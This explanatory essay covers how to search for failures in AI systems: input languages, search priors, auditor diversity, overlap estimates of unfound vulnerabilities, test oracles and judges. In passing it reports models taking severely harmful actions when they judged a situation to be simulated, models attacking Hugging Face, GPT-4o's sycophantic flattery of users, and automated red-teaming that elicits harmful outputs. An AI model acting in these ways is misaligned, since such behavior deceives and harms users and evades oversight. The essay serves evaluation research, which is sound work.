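Anthropic later rebuilt parts of the incidents as simulations. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and Opus 5 in 31%. In all the harmful runs, the model appeared to believe that the situation was fake in some way. Anthropic acknowledges a problem with this evidence, because when a model concludes that it is in a simulation, "it is correct." In the original incident, Mythos 5 said that the real internet was a simulation, and it was wrong. A simulated test can't reproduce that mistake, because in a simulation the conclusion is true.

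### Writing past incidents in the input language

A team can check for gaps in the search's input language without a complete list of channels. It can collect past incidents involving similar systems, try to write each one as a test in that language, and count those that can't be written.

In *TRACE*, Salsabil and Elbaum (2026) did a similar check for car crashes. They tried to rebuild crashes from 100 random reports in a US government database, using a driving simulator called CARLA. They excluded 17 crashes as outside the input language, because the software that converts maps for CARLA flattens the maps and can't represent overpasses or tunnels. Another 18 reports had incomplete or inconsistent data, so they don't show whether the language could express those crashes. Of the other 65 simulations, 52 reproduced the reported crash and 13 ran without a collision.

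Those 13 are harder to classify. The language model that estimated the vehicles' starting positions may have got them wrong, or the simulator may have been unable to produce the crash. Excluding the 18 unusable reports, between 17 and 30 of the remaining 82 crashes (21% to 37%) were impossible to write.

Trying to express real incidents as search inputs can also show what to fix in the input language. CARLA normally prevents vehicles from crossing solid lines or driving against traffic. These rules make sense for ordinary driving, but they exclude most head-on crashes, a common type of fatal accident. Salsabil and Elbaum altered the maps to allow both maneuvers, and 23 of their 52 reconstructed crashes are front-to-front collisions.

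Testers overestimate what the input language can express if they count a simplified version of an AI agent incident as the full incident. One of Anthropic's simulations, for example, was based on an attack by OpenAI models on the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic reasonably made the necessary exploits easy, because it wanted to measure whether models were willing to carry out the attack rather than whether they were able to.

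Even if a tester can write all of 100 randomly chosen incidents in the input language, the language could still leave out up to about 3% of incidents of that kind, at 95% confidence. This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of incidents. Salsabil and Elbaum limited their benchmark to crashes between two vehicles and left pedestrians and cyclists to future work, so their count doesn't show how well the language handles crashes involving either group.

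The check's main weakness is that it covers only known incidents. A tester running it at the end of 2025 could not have included any of the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, because the earliest happened in January 2026. Anthropic says that its testing before release had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and had no solution within the permitted scope. Later tests showed that its auditing tool could express at least a simulated version of such an exercise, but nobody had asked for one before then.

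## Measuring how narrowly the search looks

When a search could express an input but nobody asks for it, as happened with the cybersecurity exercise, the problem is the search prior. If the prior gives the failing inputs a total probability of q and the tries are independent, the search needs 1/q tries on average to find one. A complete input language and a generator that can write anything in it guarantee only that q is above zero.

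Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens misbehaves only on one exact phrase of five tokens. A program that picks five tokens at random has a 10^-25 chance of writing that phrase. At a million tries a second, it would need about 300 billion years on average. If a language model writes the tests instead and gives each token of the phrase a probability of 0.1, the phrase has a probability of 10^-5 and the search needs about 100,000 tries on average. But if the phrase is unlike ordinary text and the language model gives each token a probability of 10^-7, the phrase has a probability of 10^-35. All three searches can produce the phrase, but the language model is 10^20 times more likely than the random program to write it in the first case and 10^10 times less likely in the second.

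Testers can limit the damage from a bad learned prior by using random typing to generate a small share of the tests, say 1%. This takes little away from the rest of the search, and no input's probability can then fall below a hundredth of what random typing would give it. The random tests won't realistically find the five-token phrase, but they can catch broader faults. If a model misbehaves on one in 10,000 strings of random tokens, and the auditor never writes such strings, the search will find the fault after about a million tests in total.

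Feedback can help far more. If the target's output changed slightly whenever the first token was right, the search could find the tokens one at a time, in at most 500,000 tries instead of 10^25. Adaptive searches depend on signals like this, and some faults don't produce any.

### A fault that no search will find

A short program might take a 32-bit number and crash if it equals 3,405,691,582, a constant in the program's code. Random testing would need about 4.3 billion tries on average to find the crash, but automated code analysis finds it at once. The analysis tool passes the comparison to a solver as an equation and gets back the failing input.

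The other program computes a hash of its input and crashes if the hash equals a stored value. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any input into a 256-bit number that looks random. The analysis tool can read this condition just as easily, but nobody knows a practical way to work backward from a hash to an input. Each guess has about a 10^-77 chance of succeeding. A guess that is close to the right input gives no hint that it is close, because two inputs that differ by one character have unrelated hashes.

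Understanding the hash program completely doesn't help anyone produce the input that makes it fail, but someone reading the code can see the suspicious comparison and delete it. The fault is much easier to find than the input that triggers it, and failure search is a search for inputs. If nobody can inspect a system, no amount of searching by people or machines could rule out a fault of this kind.

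### What the theorems on search imply

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods that never repeat a try perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. In a failure search, suppose exactly one of N inputs fails and each is equally likely to be that one. Any order of trying the inputs then takes (N + 1)/2 tries on average to find it, so an order chosen by an expert does no better than a random one.

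A search can therefore beat random testing only if failures are more common in some places than in others and the search favors those places. Real failures aren't scattered evenly, so the theorem doesn't imply that all searches are equally good on real systems. For example, a model that helps with a harmful request in one wording will often help when the wording changes a little. Judging a particular search requires knowing which pattern it relies on and whether the failure in question would fit that pattern. A search built from past failures, for instance, will do well on new failures that resemble them.

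A tester might respond by choosing a prior that gives some probability to everything. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies such priors in AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate and gives more probability to those with shorter programs. Which programs are short depends on the programming language, and the paper shows that some languages make the agent behave very badly. In one construction, the prior gives very high probability to environments where any departure from a fixed routine leads to zero reward forever. The agent therefore keeps to the routine as long as its reward stays reasonably high, and never collects the evidence that would correct its belief.

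A system that only makes predictions largely escapes this problem, because the data arrive whatever it predicts and eventually outweigh a bad prior. But a failure search, like AIXI, chooses what evidence it gets. If it rarely tests long legal documents, it will have few results that could show it should test more of them. Leike and Hutter's theorem shows that giving everything a nonzero probability isn't enough to make a search correct itself. Their priors are deliberately bad, though, so the theorem doesn't show that real search priors are anywhere near as bad.

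### Where the probabilities come from

The prior often starts with people thinking of scenarios. Petri 2.0 added 70 seeds to the original 111. Anthropic says it spends most of its seed-writing time brainstorming, drawing on real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues. The writers then draft seeds, drop those that seem redundant or unlikely to be informative, and try the rest on a few models. Anthropic suggests including older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in these trials, because they misbehave more readily.

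This is an efficient way to produce seeds that work, but it favors scenarios that already make some existing model misbehave. Although the brainstorming deliberately includes behaviors that may matter only for more capable models, a seed for one of these will probably provoke nothing when the writers try it out, and may then seem worth dropping.

Anthropic also warns that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models. A model's absolute score depends on how many of the seeds could bring out the behavior, and Anthropic calls that number "largely arbitrary." Suppose a model scores 0.5 for deception on every seed that gives it a chance to deceive, and 0 on the others. With 10 such seeds among 181, its average is 0.028. Adding 10 more of these seeds raises the average to 0.052, although the model hasn't changed. Comparisons also depend on the mix of seeds if two models fail in different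 scenarios.

The number of runs matters too. For its published comparison, Anthropic ran each seed once with each of two auditors, which gave 362 transcripts per model. If a failure occurs in one audit out of 1,000, it has only about a 30% chance of appearing in those transcripts.

The auditor model supplies the rest of the prior, and language models tend to repeat themselves. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each model answer each of 100 open-ended queries from real users 50 times, with settings that encourage variety. They measured similarity by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. On this scale, answers to unrelated queries score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a query had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on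 the pair. If auditor models behave the same way, adding a second one will widen a search less than one might hope.

These figures probably overstate how similar the answers are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that unrelated queries are too weak a baseline, because any two answers to the same query share a topic and a format. They found that answers expressing different ideas in response to the same query typically have a similarity of about 0.7, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The same-query pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so an effect remains. Neither team measured how similar people's answers would be to one another.

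Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses. Of the 36 other comparisons, 23 appeared in fewer than seven responses each. Much of this variety came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors at once. An auditor with a similar bias would run one kind of scenario most of the time and dozens of others very rarely.

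Asking for originality helped only partly. With the most effective rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 34% of the responses that the labeling model could classify. The effective number of ideas, a count that gives less weight to rare ones, rose from 3.3 to at most 4.0, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Telling an auditor to be creative may spread its attempts more evenly over the scenarios it already writes without adding many new ones.

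Metaphors are only a rough guide to audits, but a team can make the same measurement on its own search. It can run several hundred audits from one seed, label the central idea of each, and calculate what share have the most common idea. It can also estimate the chance that the next audit will contain a new idea by using a rule from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, which divides the number of ideas that appear exactly once by the number of audits. If 20 ideas appear exactly once in 500 audits, that chance is about 4%.

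### What widens a search

Training can change an auditor's habits. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained "investigator" models to write prompts that make a target model show a described behavior or produce an exact text. The investigator first learns from ordinary prompts and the target's responses to work backward from a response to a prompt that could have caused it. It then practices on the behaviors of interest, and the training reinforces prompts that make the desired response more likely.

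At that point, some investigators learned a single trick, which was to ask the target to repeat the desired text. This works, but it reveals little about the target. Li and colleagues therefore added further rounds of training with the reward

log p(y|x) − λ log p_prev(x|y)

Here p(y|x) is the probability that prompt x makes the target produce response y, p_prev(x|y) is the probability that the investigators from earlier rounds would have written x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the earlier investigators gave a "repeat after me" prompt a probability of 0.5 and some other prompt a probability of 0.001. With λ = 1, the other prompt gets the higher reward unless it makes the response more than 500 times less likely than the "repeat after me" prompt does. Later rounds found other strategies, such as opening with a topic heading or a summary that leads naturally into the desired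 text.

The investigators succeeded on 100% of a subset of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, against the small model Llama-3.1 8B, and on 98% against Llama-3.3 70B. They also produced hallucinations 85% of the time. However, the researchers supplied the behaviors, so these rates show that training can find more routes to a failure that somebody has already named. The training also rewards fluent prompts, which makes the results readable but steers the search away from the gibberish strings that other attack methods have used successfully.

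Researchers can also require variety directly. The search in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had to keep its prompts diverse and find at least one failure in each of six categories, including data theft and deliberate underperformance. It found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B. With the same number of queries, human experts found 12, attack templates 18 and an earlier automated method 23. Without the diversity requirement, the search fell back on a few templates. The category requirement covers only the six categories the researchers chose, so other kinds of failure could still go untested.

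*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the results of each test influence the next one. One model writes the tests and another judges the target's responses. A program counts the tests and failures in each of 12 risk categories, such as hallucination and agents exceeding their permissions. To choose a category, it usually draws a random number for each one from a distribution based on these counts and picks the category with the highest number. Categories with many failures tend to get high numbers, and so do some that the search has barely tested. A separate rule makes the test-writing model vary features such as the subject, language or format.

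To see how much the choice of models matters, Zhang and colleagues tried all 49 pairings of seven test writers with seven judges, always with Kimi K2.6 as the target. When they replayed stored prompts, the measured failure rate was between 0% and 5.5%, depending on the judge. In the adaptive runs, it ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%. The test writer accounted for 73.9% of the variation and the judge for 5.6%. The remaining 20.5% came from particular pairings or from chance, which the experiment can't separate because each pairing ran only once.

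The failure rate averaged 57.8% across the judges when GPT-5.5 wrote the tests. The next best test writer, Grok 4.3, averaged 25.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 12.7%. A clean result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model wrote the tests, because the same tool with a stronger test writer might have found several times as many failures.

Adaptive search finds more failures partly by concentrating on fewer categories. In one 99-round run, Zhang and colleagues tested each category once in the first 12 rounds and found no failures. The first failure appeared in round 13, and 58 of the 87 rounds after the initial scan went to two categories.

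The selection rule explains why. Suppose 20 of 40 tests in one category have failed. A second category with a single clean test would get a higher random number than the first about 26% of the time, but after ten clean tests it would do so only about once in 700 draws. If 1% of the tests in a category fail, its first ten tests will all be clean about 90% of the time, and the search will then rarely test it again. The rule also counts all failures equally, so a common, mild failure can draw effort away from a rare, catastrophic one. CART partly offsets this by returning to its bank of known cases every fourth round.

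For the same reason, a stable failure rate is weak evidence that a search has done enough. In the runs with GPT-5.5 as the test writer, the average rate rose only from 57.73% at 225 tests to 57.83% at 285. That stability applies to the kinds of test the search favors, and a failure that the search hits once in 10,000 tries would have no visible effect on the average. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their rates don't estimate how often failures happen in real use.

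Several agents can widen a search by dividing the work among themselves. PentesterLab (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and had them look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents could choose where to work, specialize and follow up each other's leads. They found many issues that agents with fixed assignments had missed, but the two approaches had surprisingly few findings in common. Coordination evidently made the search more productive and also moved it to different places, so running both approaches would find more than running either alone.

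### Estimating unseen faults from overlap

When separate searches find mostly different faults, many more faults are probably still unfound. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the size of animal populations. If every trapping session catches mostly new animals, the population must be much larger than the catch.

The security company Echo published suitable data in November 2026. According to its press release, *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (IT Business Net, 2026), it had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 look for vulnerabilities in the same three open-source projects. The models first reported 446 potential findings. Echo then removed repeated reports, false positives, documented behavior and issues that an attacker couldn't reach (Mitchell, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, 2026). Of the 121 distinct issues left,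 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two and 1 by all three. Echo's models were searching code, but the same calculation works for several auditors testing one AI model.

Chao2, an estimator named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a lower bound on the total from these counts. Suppose that issue i has a probability p_i of turning up in any one search, and that the searches are independent. With three searches, the expected numbers of issues found by none, one and two of them are

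- none: Σ (1 − p_i)^3
- one: Σ 3p_i(1 − p_i)^2
- two: Σ 3p_i^2(1 − p_i)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the number of issues no model found is at least the square of the number found by exactly one model, divided by three times the number found by exactly two. For Echo's data, that is at least 100^2 / (3 × 20), or about 167 unseen issues. Adding the 121 known issues gives a total of at least about 288, so the three models together found at most about 42% of them. The usual 95% interval for the estimate of 288 is about 213 to 423 and reflects only sampling error.

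The estimate is a lower bound because some issues are harder to find than others. If all were equally easy to find, the total would be about 288. The harder some of them are, the further the true number can exceed this. Issues that none of the models could ever find do not affect the overlap at all.

The estimate is also sensitive to errors in the counts, as the table shows.

| Assumption about Echo's counts | Found by one model | Found by two | Estimated total |
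|---|---|---|---|
| Correct as reported | 100 | 20 | about 288 |
| 29 of the single-model findings are false | 71 | 20 | about 176 |
| 10 pairs of single-model findings are really the same issue | 80 | 30 | about 182 |
| 5 of the two-model matches are really different issues | 110 | 15 | about 395 |

Some of the reported issues may be false. Smith (2026), in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*, reports that Echo tried to exploit the 55 issues the models had rated high or critical, and that 13 of them didn't work at all. The second row of the table applies that failure rate to all 121 issues and assumes that every false finding came from a single model. GLM-5.3, one of the three models compared, wrote the exploits.

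Independence is harder to judge. Models with shared blind spots will overlap more in what they find than independent searches would, which makes the estimate too low but still valid as a lower bound. Specialization can make the estimate too high. If each model found every flaw of one kind and none of any other, their lists wouldn't overlap, and the formula would give a huge number of unseen flaws even though none of these kinds remained. Smith describes a flaw that only Mythos found. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol examined it but was looking for another type of attack. That could reflect specialization or chance in a single run.

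Echo ran each model only once per project, so its data can't separate differences between models from differences between runs. Suppose a single model searched code with 288 issues three times and had a one-in-six chance of finding each issue each time. On average, it would find 100 issues in exactly one run, 20 in exactly two and about 1.3 in all three, which is almost exactly what Echo found with three different models. Runs of the same scan can vary widely. In a benchmark by Snyk, another security company, nearly half of the vulnerability reports that came only from language models appeared in just one of five identical scans.

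Echo concludes that companies should use several models, and it sells a service that does this, so its interpretation deserves some caution. Whichever explanation is right, another search of the same code would probably find new issues. Running each model several times would show whether a different model finds more new issues than another run of the same one.

A comparison by SRLabs shows a similar lack of overlap. Four models together found 53 categories of vulnerability in two codebases, but only two categories appeared in all four models' results. However, one model examined only one of the codebases, and the counts include unconfirmed findings.

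### Sampling from real use

Overlap between searches helps estimate how many faults remain, but not how often users will run into them. To estimate that, testers can take a random sample of real interactions and apply the same bound as for a search's clean tries. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n clean interactions is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A million clean interactions therefore give a bound of about 3 in a million, so a service that handles a billion interactions a day could still have up to 3,000 failures a day.

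To bring that bound down to one failure a day, testers would need about 3 billion failure-free interactions, or three days of traffic. For a catastrophe that should happen less than once a year, they would need more than a trillion, or three years of traffic, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. Sampling before release therefore cannot establish that a heavily used system will never produce a failure, even if it shows that the failure is uncommon.

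The bound also assumes that the judge recognizes every failure, that the sampled interactions are independent, and that future use will resemble past use. A million requests from one company's automated process may contain little more information than a few thousand. If the model is given a new tool or attracts a new group of attackers, the old sample can suddenly become unrepresentative.

A sample contains more information than a count of failures, because some clean interactions come closer to failing than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues use this information by estimating the elicitation probability of each test query, which is the chance that the model produces a given behavior in response. Two models might both answer 10,000 queries harmlessly. If the highest elicitation probability is one in a thousand for one model and one in a trillion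 for the other, the first is much closer to failing.

The highest elicitation probability tends to rise regularly with the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit a curve to the largest probabilities in the test set and extend it to the much larger number of queries expected in deployment. Their forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. A developer could also track the highest probability during deployment to estimate how much longer the system can run at low risk.

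The method needs a named behavior whose probability someone can estimate. It also assumes that test queries resemble future ones and that the far tail of the distribution continues the pattern seen in the test set. Developers can make the test queries more representative by drawing them from past use or a small beta test. Jones and colleagues note that deliberately searching for rare failures rests on different assumptions, and they suggest weighing the two kinds of evidence against each other. Both methods would miss a fault like the one in the hash program, because the elicitation probability would stay near zero on every query except the one that triggers it.

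## Checking what the failure definition counts

A search can run an input that makes the system fail, record the failure, and still report nothing because its failure definition doesn't cover what the system did. Software testers met this problem in ordinary programs long before anyone tested language models. They call a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behavior a test oracle, and they call the difficulty of getting one the test oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, point out that none of the many advances in generating test inputs over nearly four decades of research help anyone check the results.

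An oracle is sound if everything it accepts really is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. An unsound oracle misses failures, and an incomplete one raises false alarms. Either property is easy to get alone, since an oracle that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. When a search finds nothing, the main question is whether the oracle was sound. An oracle may also have no verdict on some behavior, and a report that counts "no verdict" as a pass hides this.

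Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by how the oracle works. In 317 of them, the oracle applies a formal specification. Another 245 derive the oracle from something else, such as an earlier version of the program, and 76 rely on obvious signs of trouble such as crashes. The remaining 56 address the lack of an automatic oracle, which usually means that a person has to judge.

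### Four billion inputs and no right answer

A function that takes a single 32-bit number has 2^32, or 4,294,967,296, possible inputs. A computer can try all of them in minutes if the function is simple. Such a search has a complete input language, and its prior doesn't matter because the search tests every input. If it still misses an error, that is because the failure definition doesn't count the error as a failure.

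One simple way to round a number is to add 0.5 and then round down to a whole number. In a short program posted on GitHub, m1el (2018) compares this formula with the rounding function built into the programming language Rust for every 32-bit number. The two give different values for 16,777,217 numbers, or about 0.4%.

| Input | Formula | Rust | Inputs of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49999997 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
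| Odd whole numbers of a certain size, such as 8,388,609 | 8,388,610 | 8,388,609 | 8,388,608 |
| Negative halves, such as −2.5 | −2 | −3 | 8,388,608 |

The formula never crashes. If crashing is the failure definition, an exhaustive test passes it on all four billion inputs.

Comparing the formula with Rust shows where they differ, but not which answer is right. The first two rows are plain errors that occur because a 32-bit number can't store the sum exactly. The third row is a matter of convention, since Rust rounds halves away from zero, while Python rounds them to the nearest even number and would round −2.5 to −2, as the formula does.

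The program would also flag about a billion inputs between −0.5 and 0, for which Rust returns −0 and the formula returns 0. The two zeros are equal as numbers, but the program compares their stored bits, which differ. As posted, the program stops after 11 disagreements, before it reaches the negative numbers. The same exhaustive search would therefore find zero, about 17 million or more than a billion failures, depending on how failure is defined.

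### What a proof leaves out

Formal verification goes further than exhaustive testing. Developers write a specification of what a program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program meets it on every input, given some assumptions about the environment it runs in. The proof doesn't help if the developers specified the wrong behavior.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems, each of which coordinates several servers, and found 16 (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). None were in the coordination protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right and which the proofs covered. Two were in specifications, three were in the verification tools, and 11 were in or around the thin layer of code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and its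 users.

Both specification bugs would have let a faulty program pass. One system, IronFleet, ignores repeated copies of the same request, as most applications would expect, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues turned the feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still verified. The developers replied that they knew about the gap and hadn't taken the guarantee to include this feature, so they added a comment to the code. Whether this counts as a bug depends on what the specification was for, but a user who assumed the guarantee had its usual meaning would have been wrong about what the proof covered.

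The other bug was in a test for a photo-sharing program. One user uploads a photo and then posts a message saying so. If a second user can see the post, they should be able to see the photo too. The test was supposed to check that the photo wasn't empty, but it checked the post instead, which it had already found to be non-empty, so the check could never fail.

One of the tool bugs made the verifier approve any program, even one that asserted something false, if a component called the prover had crashed. The equivalent in failure search is a judge that reports no failure when it runs out of memory or can't open the transcript. Periodically giving the judge a few obvious failures is a good way to check that it still works.

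Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting layer had more to do with inputs. For example, the developers had assumed that the network would never deliver a message twice. The assumptions in a proof limit it much as an input language limits a search.

To test specifications, Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables pieces of a program's code and reports the changes that still satisfy the specification. When they ran it on the right function, it rediscovered the IronFleet gap after an average of 18 to about 8,000 attempts, depending on the function. If a change still passes, either the disabled code was unnecessary or the specification omits a requirement, and a person has to decide which.

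### Which collisions count

The failure definition guides any search that adapts to its results, so changing the definition can change everything the search finds. Adaptive stress testing, a method developed for aircraft and later applied to cars, is a clear example.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to find the most likely path to a failure in a simulator. At each step, a learning program chooses the disturbances, such as the wind or a pedestrian's movements, and the system under test responds. The user must supply E, the set of states that count as failures. In the aircraft tests, E contains every state in which two planes pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020, *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*).

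The learning program tries to maximize a reward with three cases:

- 0 when the simulation reaches a state in E
- −α − βd when time runs out without a failure, where d is how far the system was from failing
- −M at every other step, where M measures how unusual the chosen disturbance is

With a large α, the search ranks any failure above no failure, and it ranks failures by how likely their disturbances are, with the most likely first. Likelihood matters because a failure is almost always possible, as Lee and colleagues note. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment.

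But a likely collision isn't necessarily the car's fault. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) ran the method on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. It mostly found collisions the car could do little to avoid. In one, the car slowed down and a pedestrian walked into its side as it passed.

They then narrowed E using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. The rules calculate a minimum safe distance from the speeds, braking ability and response times involved. When the distance becomes unsafe, they specify how each party must respond. A collision now counted as a failure only if the car had broken these rules for more than a chosen fraction of the simulation:

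E_RSS = collisions in E for which f_imp > f_crit

Here f_imp is the fraction of time steps in which the car behaved improperly, and f_crit is the threshold. Corso and colleagues sampled 1,000 runs from each version of the trained search and kept those that ended in a collision. In the most common collisions under the old definition, the car had done nothing wrong. Under the new one, the car behaved improperly in every collision, and in most of them for more than 25% of the time steps. In a typical example, sensor noise made the car drive straight into a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

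The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the definition. The new reward also replaced the distance d with the fraction of improper steps, which guided the search differently and could explain some of the change in findings.

Narrowing the definition also removes any collision that the rules excuse from the results. Under the rules, an action is improper only when a collision is already imminent and the car isn't responding properly. A car that approached a crosswalk too fast and then braked as hard as required might therefore be excused. Whether an action counts as improper also depends on numbers that someone has to choose, such as the response time, which the experiment assumed to be zero. Corso and colleagues warn that such choices affect which failures a search finds.

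A second experiment, with two cars and two pedestrians, kept the same definition but rewarded the search for finding collisions or near misses unlike its earlier ones. The original search had found 25 failures, all caused by a pedestrian approaching a stopped car. The new search also found 25, but in four of them a car got too close to a pedestrian, and in six the second car got too close to the first. The definition had covered those ten failures from the beginning, so the original search had missed them because of its search prior. Someone looking only at the first 25 failures could easily have blamed the definition.

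### A failure that users liked

OpenAI's definition of failure was inadequate in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

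The update had passed OpenAI's checks. Automated evaluations of behavior generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the updated model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with reactions to the existing model. These users seemed to like the update.

Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy, although the company's published principles discouraged it. Staff had also been discussing the risk for some time, and researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI had to choose between good metrics and the testers' vague impressions, and it went with the metrics.

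The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, and on Monday OpenAI started to restore the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

The fault appeared in ordinary conversations, without any unusual input. More tests of the same kind would probably not have helped, and they might have made the update look even better. The user trial measured, among other things, how often people gave a response a thumbs-up. OpenAI says that such feedback can favor agreeable answers, and the update had added a training reward based on the same feedback. A measure like that can count sycophancy as an improvement.

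The incident also complicates the idea that people must understand a system before they know what to test. OpenAI's staff had already thought of sycophancy, and they didn't need to know how GPT-4o worked internally to do so. But they had no rule that turned the concern into a test, or that gave the testers' unease enough weight to stop a launch. The company has since said that it will add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and block launches on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good.

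### Judges with and without a category

A natural response is to make the list of failures longer, or to ask the judge to flag anything that looks wrong. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested how well either works. They studied what they call hidden intentions, meaning covert attempts by a model to steer what users believe or do, and defined ten categories:

- strategic vagueness
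- false authority
- excessive caution
- invented consensus
- unsafe code
- commercial manipulation
- political manipulation
- reinforcing the user's existing beliefs
- emotional manipulation
- disinformation

The researchers planted the behavior so that they would know the correct answers. They set up two small models to show a particular hidden intention when a certain topic came up and to respond normally otherwise. They collected responses to 4,000 prompts, 400 for each category, half with the behavior and half without. Three people checked about 10% of the labels. The test was meant to be easy, since the manipulation was overt and each case was a single question and answer.

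Classifiers trained on examples did badly when the topic changed. For several categories, their F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of manipulations they catch, fell below 0.15 out of 1. Srivastav and colleagues then tried language models as judges. In one setting, they gave the judge a description of the one relevant category, and in another, only a general instruction to look for manipulation. They also gave three of the models all ten definitions at once.

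| Judge | What it was given | Benign responses flagged | Manipulation missed | F1 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The relevant category | 10% | 12% | 0.89 | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 | All ten | 29% | 9% | 0.83 | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | No category | 19% | 20% | 0.77 | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | The relevant category | 11% | 18% | 0.84 | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | All ten | 21% | 18% | 0.78 | 80.5% |
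| GPT-5.4 | No category | 10% | 27% | 0.75 | 81.5% |
| o3 | The relevant category | 10% | 22% | 0.81 | 84% |
| o3 | All ten | 13% | 33% | 0.71 | 77% |
| o3 | No category | 3% | 52% | 0.57 | 72.5% |

The last column follows from the two error rates, because half of the cases were manipulative. By F1, all three judges did best with the relevant category, worse with all ten and worst with none. The other columns don't always follow this order. GPT-4.1 missed slightly less manipulation with all ten definitions than with the relevant one, but it flagged nearly three times as many benign responses. GPT-5.4 got about as many cases right with no category as with all ten. The full list seems mainly to have made these two models more likely to flag any response. Only o3 became clearly better at distinguishing manipulative responses from benign ones.

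When half the cases are positive, F1 favors judges that flag responses readily. A judge that flagged every response in this test would score 0.67, higher than o3's score without a category, even though o3 was right 72.5% of the time. For someone whose search found no failures, the most useful column is the share of manipulation missed. Giving o3 the relevant category cut that share from 52% to 22%.

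A search team that tells its judge which failure to look for during testing will therefore overestimate how well the judge detects failures nobody named. Even the hardest setting in this experiment gave the judge a large hint by telling it to look for manipulation. A judge would have no such hint for an unexpected failure, such as an agent that quietly stops making backups.

More capable models didn't fix the problem. When given no category, GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than the older GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulation. Claude Opus 4 had the opposite weakness to o3, missing only 2% of the manipulation but flagging 66% of the benign responses. Some of these flags may have been reasonable, because a response could contain a hidden intention it wasn't written to show. The missed cases are harder to justify. Srivastav and colleagues read the reasoning of one judge, QwQ-32B, and found that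 it often rationalized manipulative responses as harmless.

The same thing happens with longer transcripts. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, used AI agents to analyze the records of OpenAI's models attacking Hugging Face. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) quotes METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. A judge that does this will tend to miss the same failure every time it runs.

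The main experiment used only planted manipulation, and real cases may be subtler. In a smaller study, Srivastav and colleagues wrote five prompts per category that were likely to bring out the behavior and tried them on three publicly available models per category. Every model showed the relevant behavior at least once. This shows that the behavior occurs outside planted cases, but not how common it is or how well judges would detect it there.

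### Definitions that name no category

Some failure definitions don't require naming categories. The simplest is a crash, which counts as a failure whatever the program was for. This definition catches many failures in conventional software. Nine of the 11 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in the connecting layer made servers crash or hang. The other two silently produced wrong results or an incomplete recovery. Looking for crashes works much less well for language models, because a model that gives dangerous advice usually does so fluently and without any technical error. It can still be useful for agents, whose actions may crash other programs.

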